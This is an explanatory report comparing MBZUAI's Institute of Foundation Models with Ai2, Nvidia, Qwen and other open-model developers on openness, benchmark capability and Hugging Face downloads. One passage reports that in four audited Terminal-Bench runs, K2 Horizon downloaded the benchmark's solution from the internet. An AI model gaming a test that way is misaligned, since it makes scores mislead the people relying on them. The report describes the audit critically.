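# How MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models compares with other developers of open language models

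## IFM and what makes a model fully open

The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) is a research laboratory at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. It builds large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and releases them for free along with most of what went into making them, including the training text and copies of the model saved partway through training. Few developers release this much. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models are the best-known open ones, let anyone download the finished models but don't share the training data. IFM is more like research groups such as the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, which makes OLMo, and EleutherAI, the collective that made Pythia. Because a completely open model may be hardly used, how IFM compares with all these developers depends on whether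 one measures openness, capability, adoption or use in research.

Eric Xing, MBZUAI's president, founded IFM. MBZUAI (2026) dates its establishment to May 2025 and lists offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. The name is at least a year older, since MBZUAI's *Large language model K2-65B launches globally* (2024) mentions "the university's Institute of Foundation Models". The work began in December 2023 as LLM360, a project of researchers at MBZUAI, the company Petuum and several American universities. Hector Liu, who led the development of K2-65B as Petuum's head of engineering, now directs IFM's Silicon Valley lab. On Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models, LLM360 has emptied its old page and sends visitors to IFM's. It therefore seems fair to treat LLM360 and IFM as one continuous effort and to credit IFM with the earlier models.

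### The releases

The table lists each model's size in parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and the length of its pre-training in tokens (words or fragments of words). During pre-training, the long first phase, a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or a problem-solver.

| Date | Release | Parameters | Pre-training tokens |
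|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Amber | 6.7B | 1.26T |
| December 2023 | CrystalCoder | 6.7B | 1.4T |
| May 2024 | K2-65B | 65B | 1.4T |
| September 2025 | K2 Think | 32B | none by IFM (built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B) |
| December 2025 | K2-V2 | 70B | about 12T |
| January 2026 | K2 Think V2 | 70B | none of its own (built on K2-V2) |
| September 2026 | K2 Horizon 0.9B | 0.9B | 5.03T |
| September 2026 | K2 Horizon 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B | as named | 22T each |
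| September 2026 | K2 Horizon 375B-A23B | 375B | 15.1T |

The token counts come from the technical reports. Those for the first two models are from *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023), the one for K2-65B is from *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), and those for the later models are from *K2-V2* (2025) and *K2-Horizon* (2026). A name like 375B-A23B denotes a mixture-of-experts model that has 375 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each token. None of these models is related to Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

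### Weights, data and checkpoints

A finished language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines and train it further. If anyone can download the weights, the model is open-weight, regardless of what else its developer withholds. Many companies call such a model "open source".

The weights alone don't reveal what text the model was trained on. If the training data included a benchmark's questions, a high score on that benchmark means little, and only someone with the data can check whether it did. Someone who wants to train the model further also needs to know what text it has already seen, because repeated text can damage the model.

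Checkpoints are copies of the model that the developer saves at intervals during training. Researchers can use them to see when an ability appeared, or to resume training from partway through the run with something changed. If the developer releases only the final model, researchers must either study that or pay to train a model from scratch.

Liu and colleagues turned these considerations into a checklist in the 2023 LLM360 paper. It has seven items:

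1. the code for pre-training;
2. the training configuration, meaning settings such as the learning rate;
3. intermediate checkpoints of the weights;
4. intermediate checkpoints of the optimizer states, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps and needs in order to resume exactly where it stopped;
5. the mixture and sources of the data;
6. the exact order in which the model saw the data;
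7. the data itself, or scripts that rebuild it.

Items 5 and 7 differ in practice, although they look similar. Meta disclosed the data mixture of its first LLaMA model but not the processing code, and other groups then trained models on an open reconstruction of that data. Liu and colleagues point out that those models did not fully reproduce LLaMA's benchmark results.

Pythia has all seven items on this checklist, as do a few other models from 2021 and 2022. Llama 2 and the first Qwen have only the configuration, and the first Mistral model has none of the items. Anyone could download the weights of all these models, so the checklist measures what open-weight releases leave out. In short, a fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints.

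LLM360's first two models fully met the standard, Amber with 360 checkpoints and CrystalCoder with 143. K2-65B fell slightly short. Liu and colleagues saved 360 checkpoints from the first stage of its training but uploaded only 120 of them, because each takes up more than 100 GB. They also published 20 checkpoints from the second stage and the exact sequence of training data, cut into chunks that match the checkpoints.

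All seven items concern pre-training. That was reasonable in 2023, but much of what people now value in a model, such as long chains of reasoning or the use of software tools, comes from later phases. IFM has since expanded its requirements. In MBZUAI's *K2* (2025), the K2-V2 launch post, the institute says that a "360-open" model must also come with any mid-training datasets, the data for supervised fine-tuning, and the training logs. Mid-training sits between pre-training and post-training and often extends the length of text a model can handle. IFM accepts an exact composition and recipe in place of the text of the pre-training corpus, but it makes no such allowance for the mid-training and fine-tuning data, which matters for K2 Horizon.

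### Putting a number on openness

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, has published an Openness Index since 1 December 2025. Its *Openness Index Methodology* divides the score into six components worth up to three points each. Two cover whether anyone can download the weights and under what licence. Two cover access to the training data and its licence, and the company averages separate marks for pre-training and post-training data. The last two cover the technical documentation and the training code. The company then converts the total out of 18 to a score from 0 to 100.

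K2-V2, for example, gets all 6 points for its weights and all 6 for documentation and code. For data, it gets 3 out of 3 for access but only 1 out of 3 for the licence, which requires attribution. Its total is 16 out of 18, or 89 out of 100.

On 5 December 2026, fourteen entries tied for first place on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* with a score of 89. Eight belong to Ai2, including Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, and two are versions of Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative. The other four are IFM's K2 Think V2 and K2-V2, the latter listed at three settings of reasoning effort. IFM has shared first place since at least January 2026, when MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) reported the tie with Olmo 3. At the low end of the scale, the small closed model GPT-5 nano scored 6.

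K2 Horizon is not among the fourteen. The fifteenth entry has 83 points, so K2 Horizon either scored at most 83 or has not been scored yet.

None of the index's components covers intermediate checkpoints, so a developer could publish a single final file, with full data and code, and still score 89. The 2023 checklist remains the better guide for studying how a model develops during training, but the index is better on licences and post-training data, which the checklist doesn't cover. A high score isn't meant as praise, since Artificial Analysis (2025) acknowledged at the launch that safety, competition or regulation can be good reasons to withhold something.

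### What the other developers release

Ai2 is the closest match to IFM. Its newest language model on the leaderboard, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, comes with its full pre-training and post-training data, code, and checkpoints from the stages of training. Apertus has the same leaderboard marks for every component and, with 70 billion parameters, is as large as K2-V2. Hugging Face, which develops models as well as hosting them, released SmolLM3 in July 2025 with its data mixture, training configuration and intermediate checkpoints. SmolLM3 is a much smaller model, with 3 billion parameters.

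Pythia remains the standard for this kind of release. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each size from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, along with the training data in its original order. But the models date from early 2023 and were trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with 22 trillion for most of the K2 Horizon family. Neither Pythia nor SmolLM3 is among the top fifteen entries in the Openness Index, but Artificial Analysis may not have rated them.

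Nvidia sits in between. Its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scores 83, and it trails the leaders only on access to data, where it gets one point less. Nvidia discloses the full data mixture and shares a substantial part of the text, but not all of it. This is unusually generous for a large company with products to sell, and it makes the gap between IFM and the commercial labs smaller than the labels "open-weight" and "fully open" suggest.

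The big open-weight families are further from being fully open. As of 20 November 2026, the newest large models from Alibaba and DeepSeek in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models* were Qwen3.8, with up to 2.4 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 552 billion. Both have open weights, but neither company publishes its pre-training corpus. The same is true of Meta's Llama 4, from April 2025, which also has a more restrictive licence. The European Open Source AI Index, a database of openness claims, uses Llama and OLMo as its examples of opposite ends of the scale, and finds little about Llama open apart from the weights.

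The big companies show no sign of moving towards fuller disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of major developers that included Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, found that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Companies disclosed least about training data and computing resources. New indicators and newly added companies may account for part of the fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that open release is only loosely associated with transparency, since a company can publish weights and explain very little.

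### K2 Think and its Qwen base

IFM's releases don't all fit the definition equally well. MBZUAI developed K2 Think with the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, and they announced it as "fully open source", from the training data and weights to the code for running it (MBZUAI and G42, 2025). But IFM built it on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which it trained further to reason through problems at length.

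IFM released the training data for only this second step. The roughly 18 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for the first step stayed private, as did its training code and intermediate checkpoints. K2 Think therefore does about as badly as Qwen2.5 on the 2023 checklist. In *Assessing data transparency*, a guide for the European index, Blankvoort (2026) observes that developers often publish the fine-tuning data of a model whose base data is proprietary, and gives this as a reason to judge the two separately. Artificial Analysis also warns that a third-party base can limit a derived model's score.

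IFM and its partners more or less conceded the point four months later, when they launched K2 Think V2 on IFM's own K2-V2 base and MBZUAI (2026) described it as "the first to be open from end-to-end". V2 can fairly be called open from end to end, whereas the first K2 Think is best understood as an open-weight model with open post-training.

### K2-V2 and borrowed answers

IFM trained K2-V2 from scratch, and LLM360's *K2-V2* collection on Hugging Face includes the weights and separate datasets for pre-training, mid-training and fine-tuning. However, some of the data was generated with other developers' models. The answers in the fine-tuning set came from GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The pre-training corpus contains far more generated text, including about 950 billion words of questions and answers that, according to *K2-V2*, IFM produced with a small model from Mistral.

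K2-V2 still counts as fully open by the seven items, even though its fine-tuning data includes answers by GPT-OSS. IFM published the data, and its origin doesn't affect whether someone can repeat the training run. Artificial Analysis appears to agree, since it gives K2-V2 full marks for data access. But the GPT-OSS answers do limit how far researchers can trace the model's behavior. A researcher who notices an odd habit in K2-V2 can search the fine-tuning data for its origin and may well find it in an answer by GPT-OSS, but can't trace it further because OpenAI has not published GPT-OSS's training data.

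That is a minor drawback for most purposes, but it does bear on MBZUAI's description of K2 Think V2 as "sovereign". MBZUAI says in its January post that the model uses "only IFM-curated data", but it also mentions science questions from Nvidia's Nemotron dataset. IFM chose and filtered the material, though a good deal of it came from elsewhere.

### K2 Horizon: the launch and what followed

When MBZUAI launched K2 Horizon on 3 September 2026, it announced that all six models came with weights, code, training data and methodology, but some of this material was not yet available. Cornelißen (2026) checked the release the next day in *K2 Horizon*, an article for the German site KIberblick. All six models had an Apache 2.0 licence, and the 7B model's checkpoints, data and code were public, according to its description page. For the 375B flagship, IFM had released only the final checkpoint and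 said that the rest "will be released". Links from the model pages to two datasets returned an access error.

Another page from launch week, IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, makes the same promise, also in the future tense. The 32B model was unfinished, and IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B FP8* describes the download as a first-stage checkpoint, with the final one to come. IFM was starting to release some of the data, under different names from the ones Cornelißen tried. One repository, IFM's *SFT-Reasoning*, had a description but no data files on 3 September, while by the following day Hugging Face was displaying rows from another, Pretrain-Behaviors. IFM had announced the release before finishing the uploads, so for a while the largest "fully open" model was only open-weight. That was a real fault in a release whose main selling point was completeness.

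IFM has since largely kept this promise, according to its own inventory. In November 2026, *K2-Horizon* listed and linked to final weights for all six models, including the 32B, along with 380 checkpoints, 21.6 TB of training data and 17 code repositories. The five larger models have 68 to 70 checkpoints each and the smallest has 36, so each has fewer than Amber or K2-65B had. Storage is a plausible reason, since the flagship's final weights take up 758 GB and 68 copies of that size would take up about 50 TB. Cornelißen's check took place two months before this inventory, so the claim that the downloads are complete relies on IFM's own account.

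The inventory omits the mid-training and post-training data. All 21.6 TB belong to pre-training. For the later phases, IFM provides the pipelines (the programs that produced the data) and says that others can use them to regenerate it. The pipelines are useful, since developers seldom disclose them, but having them isn't the same as having the data. Programs that call language models will not produce the same text twice, and running them at this scale costs money that a university group may not have.

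How much this matters depends on the standard. K2 Horizon does well on the 2023 checklist, which covers only pre-training, although the inventory has no separate entry for optimizer states or the order of the data. It does not meet the terms IFM set for K2-V2 in December 2025, which call for the mid-training and fine-tuning datasets themselves. On the Openness Index, a model that matched K2-V2 in everything else but shared no substantial post-training data would get 14.5 of 18 points, for a score of 81. K2-V2 is therefore the more completely open of the two, but K2 Horizon also has published pre-training data and checkpoints, and it has more than five times as many parameters as K2-V2 or Apertus, the largest models that score 89 on the index.

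## How capable IFM's models are

K2 Horizon 375B is probably the most capable model released with its pre-training data, but it is well behind the best open-weight models. On 22 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models, listed it at 18 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro led with 46. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which has about a fourteenth as many parameters as K2 Horizon, scored 20.

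### Claims for the earlier models

IFM has often compared its models with competitors' previous-generation models. In May 2024 MBZUAI said that K2-65B beat Llama 2 70B with 35% less compute, a real gain in efficiency, but Meta had released Llama 3 the month before. In December 2025 *K2-V2* reported that the new 70B model outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which was more than a year old, and approached the newer Qwen3-235B. IFM also called K2-V2 the strongest fully open model, and included Ai2's Olmo 3.1 32B in its charts as a reference.

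The claims for K2 Think were bolder. In September 2025, MBZUAI and G42 announced that this 32-billion-parameter model outperformed reasoning models 20 times larger, and Cheng, Fan and colleagues described its performance as "frontier" in *K2-Think*. Researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab disputed the evaluation the same month. They found that the training data included at least 87 of the 173 Omni-MATH competition problems IFM had used for testing, and about 22% of the programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They also objected that K2 Think had three attempts at each problem and an outside model to plan the solution and pick the best answer, while its rivals had one attempt and no help. IFM had also run OpenAI's GPT-OSS at medium reasoning effort, although a higher setting was available.

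The overlap with the training data is the most serious of these flaws, because it can inflate the scores. Critics could find it only because the post-training data was public. The extra help is easier to defend, because IFM presented K2 Think as a "reasoning system" rather than a bare model. But the help makes the comparison with bare models unfair, and the claim about models 20 times larger depended on that comparison.

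### K2 Horizon's results

In its November 2026 paper, *K2-Horizon*, IFM compares the K2 Horizon flagship with four open-weight models from around the same time: GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, MiniMax M3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and Inkling from the American start-up Thinking Machines. All four have more parameters than K2 Horizon. The table gives nine of the paper's 18 measures, as percentages.

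| Benchmark | What it tests | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax M3 | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified | long tasks using several software tools | 65.3 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 45.5 | 34.3 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | questions about a body of code, without internet access | 48.4 | 46.4 | 42.3 | 25.5 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | work at a computer's command line | 70.2 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 55.1 | 53.9 |
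| τ³-Banking | customer support for a financial company | 34.0 | 34.6 | 15.3 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| BrowseComp | finding information on the web | 72.8 | – | 83.5 | 77.1 | 44.4 |
| SciCode | programming for scientific research | 42.7 | 50.5 | 45.4 | 46.1 | 39.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | expert-level questions in many subjects | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 31.9 | 28.4 |
| CritPt | research-level physics | 8.6 | 20.9 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
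| AA-Omniscience accuracy | recall of facts | 23.0 | 24.3 | 16.7 | 41.6 | 22.6 |

K2 Horizon comes first on two of the 18 measures and second on eight. It does best on agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, and worst on science. It comes second on CritPt, but GLM-5.2 scored more than twice as high. GLM-5.2 is the stronger model overall and leads on 14 of the 17 measures for which both have scores.

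Both first places are on tests outside the Intelligence Index. The model's download page, IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, says the rivals' scores come from Artificial Analysis where available and otherwise from IFM's own testing software. Developers usually know how to get the best results from their own model and have less reason to put the same effort into others, so a two-point lead on SWE-Atlas-QnA is weak evidence. The lead of more than five points on Toolathlon-Verified is more convincing.

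IFM also audited the flagship's Terminal-Bench score for cheating. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed the 500 successful attempts out of 712 and flagged 24. In four, K2 Horizon had downloaded the benchmark's solution from the internet. Counting all 24 as failures lowers the score from 70.2% to 66.9%, which would still rank second. However, IFM doesn't report auditing its rivals' scores, which may also include some cheating.

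Most of the rise in the Terminal-Bench score during post-training came from fine-tuning on worked examples. The score was 37.8% at the end of mid-training and 46.1% after reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and software rewards success. Fine-tuning then raised it to 70.2%. IFM generated the examples mainly with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, two open-weight models from companies it is trying to catch, so it owes some of its progress to those companies. Some of the examples used the same command-line interface as the benchmark, so part of the gain came from practice with that interface. It rejected 3.26 badly formatted replies per attempt before fine-tuning and 0.11 afterwards.

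### From second place to tenth

In its own test at the launch on 3 September, Artificial Analysis gave the flagship 47 on the Intelligence Index, 30 points more than its predecessor. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reproduced the post reporting this result. In August, Qwen3.8 27B had scored 52, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had both scored 53.

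These scores are comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) moved from version 4.1 of the index to 4.1.1 on 6 August, but most models' scores changed by less than a point. IFM used the 4.1.1 settings for its paper. According to Artificial Analysis, version 4.1 gave 34% of the weight to agentic tests, 24% each to coding and scientific reasoning, and 18% to general tests. Applying those weights to the paper's figures, and splitting them equally within a category where the methodology gives no finer breakdown, gives a score of 47, which is consistent with the published one.

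The same calculation gives about 51 for GLM-5.2, 44 for MiniMax M3, 42 for Inkling and 38 for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The result for GLM-5.2 is slightly below its published score, so the method is only approximate. Still, K2 Horizon would rank second of the five on the composite as well. Its weakness in science lowers its score somewhat, and the index doesn't include its best agentic results, but neither explains most of the difference between the paper and the leaderboard.

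The main reason is that IFM left Qwen3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 out of the flagship's main comparison. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had placed Kimi K3 within three points of Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 in June. That puts Kimi K3 at about 57, ten points above K2 Horizon. IFM's previous model scored 17, so K2 Horizon narrowed IFM's gap with the open-weight leader from about 40 points to about 10.

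IFM included newer rivals in MathErrataBench, its test of whether models can find errors in mathematics papers. Of 717 known errors in 200 preprints, K2 Horizon found 35.7%, compared with 51.5% for GLM-5.3, 48.8% for Kimi K3 and 33.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The best closed model, GPT-6 Astra, found 77.4%. The scoring doesn't penalize false alarms, so it favors models that report many errors. K2 Horizon ranked fourth of the six open-weight models, which probably reflects its position more fairly than second of five.

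The index has since changed a great deal, and K2 Horizon's score has fallen by more than half:

| Date in 2026 | Index version | K2 Horizon 375B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| August (Qwen) and September (K2 Horizon) | 4.1.1 | 47 | 52 |
| Late October | 4.3.2 | 31 | 34 |
| 22 November | 5.0.1 | 18 | 20 |

The October figure for K2 Horizon is from Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, which puts the median for large open-weight models at 18. The score fell in the autumn because Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, a science test on which K2 Horizon had scored 87%, and replaced other tests with harder ones. Raschka (2026) warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. K2 Horizon has scored about nine-tenths as much as Qwen3.8 27B under all three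 versions, so the harder tests haven't changed how the two compare.

But the leading models have improved too. K2 Horizon ranked tenth of the twelve models in the November comparison, level with Beam 1.0, a 501-billion-parameter model from the American company Reflection. Tencent Hy4 scored 35, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 33 and GLM-5.3 32. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead of 28 points over K2 Horizon is much larger than Kimi K3's had been, but the change of version makes it impossible to say how much the gap has grown.

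Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which estimates general capability from all its tests. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest in its *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (>150B)* with 337, followed by Tencent Hy4 with 326, Amazon Ergo with 323 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 321. K2 Horizon was not among the twelve entries.

### The smaller models and the comparison with Qwen3.8 27B

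IFM's small models compare better with models of similar size than its flagship does. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, K2 Horizon 7B scored 72.4% and Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen3.5 9B scored 50.8%. The 3.7B model scored 65.6%, compared with 41.2% for Qwen3.5 4B. Both scored lower than those Qwen models on GPQA Diamond, so they share the flagship's weakness in science. The 0.9B model beat Qwen3.5 2B at programming and competition mathematics, but scored 27.3% on GPQA Diamond, half of Qwen3.5 2B's score.

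Independent tests support the claims for the 7B model. On 27 October it scored 21 on version 4.3.2 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *小規模オープンウェイトAIモデルの比較(4B~40B)*, a comparison of open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters. Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, scored 17, and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 15. For its size, the 7B model's result is arguably more impressive than the flagship's. K2 Horizon 36B-A4B scored 25, behind only Qwen3.8 27B, which scored 34 at its highest reasoning setting.

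The 32B K2 Horizon model has been criticized for trailing Qwen3.8 27B despite being larger, and IFM's own figures show that it does. Qwen is ahead on seven of the nine measures in the paper, including Terminal-Bench (79.8% to 62.6%) and τ³-Banking (48.0% to 24.1%). The two models tie on how often they avoid making up an answer, and K2 Horizon is slightly ahead on recall of facts. The unfinished version that IFM released in September was weaker, scoring 58.3% on avoiding made-up answers compared with 69.7% for the final version, according to IFM.

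Incomplete post-training may be part of the explanation. IFM used reinforcement learning on the flagship and its three smallest models but not on the 32B and 36B-A4B models. The 7B model, which received it, scored 25.8% on τ³-Banking, slightly better than the 32B. This suggests IFM could still improve the 32B, although the comparison is inexact because IFM tested the two models slightly differently. Reinforcement learning alone would probably not close a 17-point gap on Terminal-Bench, since it added only about eight points for the flagship.

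The criticism overlooks the 32B model's value for research. IFM trained it on the same data as the 36B-A4B, so researchers can directly compare an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model. The 36B-A4B scores within a few points of the 32B on every benchmark while using about a seventh as many parameters per token. But IFM also lists running an assistant on one's own machine among the 32B's purposes, and Qwen3.8 27B is a better choice than the 32B for that.

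The criticism doesn't go far enough. Qwen3.8 27B also beats the 375B flagship on six of the nine measures that the paper gives for both, and on every version of the index in the table above. Qwen3.8 27B is no longer the best model of its size, either. By 20 November, Nanbeige4.3-33B had passed it on the Progress Index, scoring 306 to Qwen's 303, while K2 Horizon 36B-A4B scored 281, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. Alibaba's Qwen4 35B A3B and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini have since overtaken both Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B, according to Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*.

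### The strongest fully open model

IFM's lead over the other fully open developers is harder to measure because few recent tests include their models. On 5 December, Artificial Analysis listed no current Intelligence Index score for Olmo 3.1 32B, Apertus 70B, K2-V2 or K2 Think V2, so the evidence for K2 Horizon's lead is indirect. In December 2025, IFM said K2-V2 was the strongest fully open model. If that was right, its successor K2 Horizon, which scored 30 points higher, should be well ahead of Olmo 3.1 and Apertus. IFM may have overrated K2-V2 somewhat, but probably not by 30 points.

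The comparison looks different in each size class:

- **Above 150 billion parameters:** None of the other fully open developers has a model this large. The nearest equivalent is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and K2 Horizon 375B beats it on all 17 measures for which IFM gives both scores.
- **40 to 150 billion:** IFM has only K2-V2 and K2 Think V2, which are the same size as Apertus 70B. Nvidia is stronger here. Its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 14 on the index in November and tops the class on the Progress Index in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*.
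- **4 to 40 billion:** K2 Horizon 36B-A4B and 7B are among the better open-weight models, and Olmo 3.1 32B is not among the twelve entries in either the October or the November comparison. That makes a lead for IFM likely, but it isn't a direct test.
- **Below 4 billion:** K2 Horizon 3.7B beats Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B on all ten tests they share. IFM didn't test it against Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which is slightly smaller and more than a year older.

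The answer also depends on whether users require published mid-training and post-training data, which K2 Horizon lacks. Those who do have to choose among older models such as Olmo 3.1 and IFM's K2-V2, and the evidence that K2-V2 is stronger comes from IFM.

Pythia doesn't belong in this ranking because EleutherAI built it for experiments on how language models learn, where the checkpoints and the ordered training data matter more than test scores. Small models also suit this work because a university group can afford to run them hundreds of times. EleutherAI trained Pythia on far less text than the other models and didn't turn it into an assistant, so it would come last on any of these tests.

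Capability does matter for some research. IFM argues in *K2-V2* that training a weak model to reason yields little scientific insight. Someone studying how a model learns to use tools over dozens of steps could use K2 Horizon 7B, but not Pythia, which lacks that ability.

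## Downloads and derivative models

IFM's models have far fewer downloads than Qwen, Llama or DeepSeek, and fewer than those of Ai2, the most similar fully open developer. K2-V2-Instruct, the assistant version of K2-V2, had 5,340 downloads on Hugging Face in a month, according to LLM360's *K2-V2* collection as of March 2026. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 153.6 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in February. Download counts are a crude measure, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

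### What counts as a download

Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, whether they come from a person or a program. A program that fetches a model each time it starts can therefore add many downloads, even though nobody has chosen the model again. Software tests are a common cause. They run automatically after every change to the code, usually with a small model because it loads quickly. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, fetches Meta's OPT-125M in its tests. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that hardly anyone uses that model for anything else.

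Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal records, which count at most one download per user per model per day. They consider the public counts less precise. Even in the internal records, they found that outdated software kept loading old models that nobody was really using, so their main analysis counts only downloads within a year of a model's creation. That rule would exclude all 2026 downloads of Pythia, Amber and K2-65B.

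Download counts can also understate use. A company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers from its own machines. Cloud providers keep their own copies, and some developers get their models from other sites, such as ModelScope. Lambert and Brand acknowledge all this but find that downloads correlate strongly with their other usage data.

Download counts also cover different periods. Hugging Face's model pages show downloads over the last month, while most of Lambert and Brand's figures are running totals. A total for a two-year-old model can't be compared directly with a monthly figure for a new one.

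### Totals for the larger developers

*The ATOM Report* covers about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. Lambert and Brand obtained historical download data from Hugging Face for six large developers, and since July 2025 they have recorded the public totals daily. They removed unusual spikes from the historical data but not from the later figures, so automated downloads may have inflated the recent growth.

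By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million downloads and Llama had 476.0 million. DeepSeek had reached 128.2 million in January. Ai2 gained 14.8 million between August 2025 and late March 2026, about half of Nvidia's 30.7 million. A fully open developer can evidently get millions of downloads, although Ai2 still has far fewer than Qwen.

Part of Qwen's lead comes from its range of small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads in the report. Lambert and Brand say that a 1.5-billion-parameter model routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as a 400-billion-parameter one. Before K2 Horizon, IFM's only small models in the series were Amber and CrystalCoder, both from 2023.

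Small models also raise the download totals of EleutherAI and Hugging Face. On 23 May 2026, Pythia-160M had 13.4 million downloads and Hugging Face's SmolLM2-135M had 13 million, ranking them eighth and ninth among models with fewer than a billion parameters. Models this small are convenient for both software tests and experiments, and the download counts combine both uses.

No LLM360 or IFM model was in the top ten of any size class. The top ten was easiest to enter in the class of 50 to 100 billion parameters, which includes K2-65B and K2-V2. Meta's Llama 3 70B was tenth there, with 3.4 million downloads since April 2024, or about 136,000 a month. That monthly average is roughly 24 times the combined March downloads of K2-V2 and K2-V2-Instruct.

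IFM's absence from the report's regional charts is less informative. Lambert and Brand assign each developer to the United States, China or Europe according to its headquarters, so the charts have no line for the United Arab Emirates.

### IFM's own figures

The table gives monthly downloads from Hugging Face. K2-Chat is the assistant version of K2-65B.

| Model | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
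| Amber | 7,900 (May 2024) | 2,400 (July 2026) |
| CrystalCoder | 413 (June 2024) | 184 (July 2026) |
| K2-65B | 4,660 (June 2024) | 66 (May 2026) |
| K2-Chat | 18 (June 2024) | 2,250 (May 2026) |
| K2-V2 | 357 (March 2026) | – |
| K2-V2-Instruct | 5,340 (March 2026) | 3,114 (July 2026) |
| K2 Think | – | 209 (July 2026) |
| K2 Think V2 | – | 1,008 (July 2026) |

The 2024 counts are from LLM360's *Amber* collection and the LLM360 account page, and the May 2026 counts are from LLM360's *K2-V1*. The July figures are from IFM's *Pebble* collection, LLM360's *K2-V2-Instruct*, Cheng and colleagues' download page for K2 Think, and MBZUAI's download page for K2 Think's successor.

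The five IFM models with July counts had about 6,900 downloads in total. Ai2 averaged about 1.9 million a month over the previous autumn and winter. The months differ and the July figures leave out several IFM models, but adding the most recent counts for K2-65B, K2-Chat and K2-V2 brings IFM's total to only about 10,200.

Small counts like these are also unstable. K2-65B's count was at its low of 66 in May, and its page on MBZUAI's IFM account later showed 642, the figure included in that total. One research group running a few experiments could produce a change like that, so it is not good evidence of a trend.

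IFM's datasets get more downloads than its models. TxT360, the pre-training corpus, had 55,000 downloads in the March count, ten times as many as K2-V2-Instruct. The mid-training set TxT360-Midas had 1,490 and the fine-tuning set TxT360-3efforts had 2,880. In May, the data for K2-65B had 5,210, far more than the model itself. A set of reinforcement-learning problems in IFM's *Guru* collection had 755 in August. Automated downloads can inflate dataset counts too, but the pattern is consistent with other developers valuing IFM's data more than its finished models.

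LLM360 moved its repositories to the IFM account between late May and late July 2026. Searching for downloads and derivative models under only one name can therefore miss part of the history, and adding the counts from both can include the same model twice.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 models have names very similar to those of IFM's models. In March 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* collection showed 220,000 monthly downloads for Kimi-K2-Thinking, about a thousand times as many as IFM's K2 Think had in July. Attributing even one Kimi model to IFM would greatly overstate IFM's adoption.

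### K2 Horizon and the Relative Adoption Metric

K2 Horizon gave IFM its first full range of small models. According to Cornelißen, each of the six models had between 151 and 220 downloads one day after the launch on 3 September 2026. Raw download totals are not useful for judging such a new release because older models have had years to accumulate downloads.

Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) for this purpose. It compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

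RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

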